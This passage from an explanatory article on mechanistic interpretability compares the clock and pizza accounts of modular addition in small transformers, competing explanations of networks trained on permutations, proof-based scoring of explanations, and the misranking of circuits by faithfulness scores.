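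The pizza network learned extra circles with twice the frequency. In the 12-number example, doubling the angles puts 5 and 11 together at 300°. The opposite direction is 120°, the position of 4 on the original circle, so subtracting the new midpoint gives the answer that the original circle could not. In the trained network, these extra circles contributed little to the final predictions.

Zhong and colleagues used two main tests to tell the algorithms apart. The first, gradient symmetry, compares how a score responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. Averaging treats the two inputs alike, so the two gradients should point the same way, giving a cosine of 1. With multiplication, the sensitivity to a depends on b, so the gradients generally differ. The cosine was 0.99 for the pizza network and 0.33 for the clock network.

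Distance irrelevance is the spread of the right answer's score among input pairs with the same a − b, divided by that score's spread among all input pairs. It is 0 if a − b completely determines the score. It was 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network.

They also compared the pizza network's scores with both formulas, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, but the clock formula still explained 75%. If they had tested only the clock formula, 75% might have seemed like decent support for it.

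Many networks fit neither account. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had clearly circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left those networks for later work.

### One algorithm or two?

Two papers from 2025 challenge the distinction between the clock and the pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the MLP's neurons by frequency and examined the numbers entering each group. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance. The input pairs filled the same disc in both, the shape that midpoints form, so the supposed clock network was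 evidently averaging too.

Their explanation starts from a formula for the input to a single neuron, cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′). If φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, the inputs to the group depend only on the midpoint of the points for a and b, which has two coordinates. If φ and φ′ are unrelated, the inputs depend on the two points separately, which takes four coordinates. Neither case matches a finished clock, which has a single circle of angle sums. They measured φ and φ′ in hundreds of networks and found them closely matched with both kinds of attention. This is compatible with the products that Nanda and colleagues found, because those came from fitting the neurons' outputs, and setting negative inputs to zero introduces products.

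Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both kinds of transformer use the same algorithm, but their appendix makes this hard to accept in full. Neither of the original tests always separates the two kinds, but their distributions of gradient symmetry still differ greatly (0.78 on a standard measure of the difference between distributions, compared with 0.21 for distance irrelevance). They also found that ordinary attention acts as a weak nonlinearity, giving some neurons a term that already depends on a + b. The network with ordinary attention therefore seems to mostly average and multiply a little. Matching shapes can't show that the algorithms are the same, because different computations can use the same shape.

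McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe the different networks with a single, more abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can determine a number. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13, it must be 10. In their account, neurons of one frequency narrow the answer down to an approximate group of candidates, and with a few frequencies, only the right answer is in every group. They prove that the number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and found this pattern in trained networks.

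The clock and pizza have been compared to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store the list of nodes differently. Whether the programs use one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description includes. The abstract description explains why the networks need only a few circles, but it leaves out the factor that depends on a − b. Predicting which sums the pizza network is most likely to get wrong requires the more detailed description.

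A mechanism can also be hard to find because researchers look for it in the wrong coordinates. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly all frequencies, unlike networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the multiplying networks use only a few if the numbers are ordered as successive powers of a suitable number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which covers every number except 0. The networks turn multiplication into addition by adding exponents. Multiplying 2 = 3² by 4 = 3⁴ gives 3⁶ = 1, which is right because 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

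### The dispute over permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements in a way that can be undone. Another example is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Researchers who studied networks trained on this second group disagreed about which algorithm the networks had learned.

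Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a generalisation of the clock that uses group representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each element x of a group so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). In their account, the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them in the MLP, and scores each possible answer z by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(xyz⁻¹). This sum is largest when z = xy. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2 cos w(a + b − c), the clock's score.

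Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the main network's scores. The MLP contains readable information that the network doesn't need. In the neurons for the more important representation, ρ(x) and ρ(y) explained 39.6% and 37.1% of the variance, while their product, ρ(xy), explained only 11.3%. Removing the ρ(x) and ρ(y) terms from the activations did not change the loss, but removing the ρ(xy) term raised it from 0.000002 to 7.55.

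Dashiell Stander and colleagues then studied the same kind of network and described a different algorithm, based on cosets. One such coset is the set of all rearrangements that move the object in place 1 to place 3. In their account, the inputs to a neuron from x and y cancel when the combined rearrangement belongs to that neuron's coset. When the neuron is active, its output weights favour answers outside the coset. The network can combine many such neurons to rule out every answer but one.

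Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups were right about individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. For the most common representation of the five-object group, the network learns five evenly spaced vectors, and each rearrangement permutes them. There is at least one neuron for every ordered pair (s, t) of these vectors. Together they give answer z the score

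−Σ sᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)t × ReLU(uᵀ(s − t)),

where the sum runs over all pairs, u is a fixed vector, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.

With suitable scaling, sᵀt is 0.8 when s and t are the same vector and −0.2 when they are different. For the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves every vector in place. Pairs of identical vectors contribute nothing because s − t = 0, and every other pair contributes +0.2 times its ReLU factor. A wrong answer moves some vectors onto others, and each pair (s, t) in which t lands on a different vector s contributes −0.8 times its factor instead. If u distinguishes the five vectors, at least one of these factors is positive, so the right answer always scores highest.

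This account also explains something Chughtai and colleagues had left open, which is why networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The first needs at least five vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the second needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

### Scoring an explanation by what it can prove

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each one into a proof about the network's accuracy. A program takes the network's weights and the proposed explanation, then returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. It must never return too high a figure, even if the explanation is wrong. The program works as follows:

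1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.

2. For each input, it finds a lower limit on the gap between the idealised network's score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one.

3. It finds an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones, in the direction that would shrink this gap.

4. It counts the inputs for which the gap is larger than the possible difference.

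If the gap is at least 10 and the real scores can shrink it by at most 7, the real network's answer must be correct. If they could shrink it by 12, the program can't guarantee a correct answer for that input, even if the network gives one.

Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements gives its exact accuracy without any understanding of the network, so the proof also has to take less computation than this exhaustive check. The formula above reduces the computation because its scores depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so if the idealised network is right on one pair, it is right on all of them.

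The two measures of completeness are therefore how close the guarantee is to the true accuracy and how much computation the proof saves. If an explanation omits some of the weights, the program has to use the worst case for them, which lowers the guarantee. A probe's accuracy is not lowered in this way by the parts of the network that the probe leaves out.

The researchers trained 100 networks and checked each one exhaustively, which took 2.20 seconds on average and found an average accuracy of 100%. Proofs based on the five-vector account took an average of 0.75 seconds. They guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but nothing for roughly half, and the average guaranteed accuracy was 50.4%. The proofs based on cosets guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network.

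Many of the failures revealed real gaps in the five-vector account. In some networks, u differed between pairs of vectors, and others lacked some pairs. Yet all 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier papers described, so checking only those properties would not have shown the differences.

Interventions had not revealed them either. Stander's group had supported the coset account with a series of causal edits. Wu and colleagues repeated the edits on a network for which that account could not be right, and the results still favored the account.

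A successful proof supports an explanation much more strongly than a failed one counts against it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the coset account may have scored 0% partly because its proof used needlessly pessimistic assumptions. The work discussed here also applies the method only to small networks whose possible inputs a computer can list in full. A language model has far too many possible inputs for an exhaustive check, and nobody has an equally exact definition of the right answer for most of them.

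### When several circuits fit the same behaviour

Researchers usually judge a circuit in a language model by replacing the signals from everything outside the circuit and measuring how closely the output matches that of the intact model. A close match doesn't mean the circuit is the only one, or even the best one.

A circuit's score depends partly on what replaces the units outside it. Suppose two units both output x, which is 0 or 1, and a network answers "yes" when their sum is above 0.5. If a researcher keeps either unit and replaces the other's output with 0, the network is always right. Each unit is then a perfect circuit on its own, and a search for the smallest circuit would return one of them and miss the redundancy. If the researcher instead replaces the other unit's output with its value from a random other input, the network can answer "yes" when x is 0. With 0 and 1 equally common,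 it is right only 75% of the time.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often such scores favour the wrong circuit. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They gave each circuit a standard faithfulness score, based on how much its output probabilities differ from the intact model's. They then ran each circuit on new prompts, replacing the signals outside it with values from other prompts, and counted how often it gave the same answer as the intact model. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score matches the intact model's answer less often.

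They first made alternatives to published circuits by swapping some of their parts, so the results did not depend on any search method. One task was to complete a range of years with a later year, and for this task they counted valid completions on the new prompts instead of matches with the intact model. The faithfulness score misranked 4.4% of pairs of alternatives when the replacement values came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the circuit with the better score gave a valid year 25.5 percentage points less often on average than the other circuit. With replacements from other prompts, the score misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of circuits that four automated search methods had found for language models.

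They also used partly synthetic networks whose mechanisms are known. Even in these networks, an alternative sometimes scored higher than the true circuit while reproducing much less of the network's behaviour. On one task, when the replacement values were zeros, the score misranked the true circuit and an alternative in 71.7% of comparisons.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replacements, which give the circuit inputs unlike those it normally receives. When they restored some of the original signals, 96 of 100 selected misrankings reversed, which supports their explanation for those cases. The percentages are harder to interpret. The faithfulness score uses full probabilities, while the comparison on new prompts counts only matching answers for most tasks, so the two can disagree about circuits that are nearly equally good. That comparison also replaces the signals outside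 the circuit, so the high rates for replacement with zeros partly show that circuits rank differently under the two kinds of replacement.

The comparison on new prompts also covers only answers, so it can't show whether a circuit works the same way as the intact model. The clock and the pizza would both pass, since they give the same answers.
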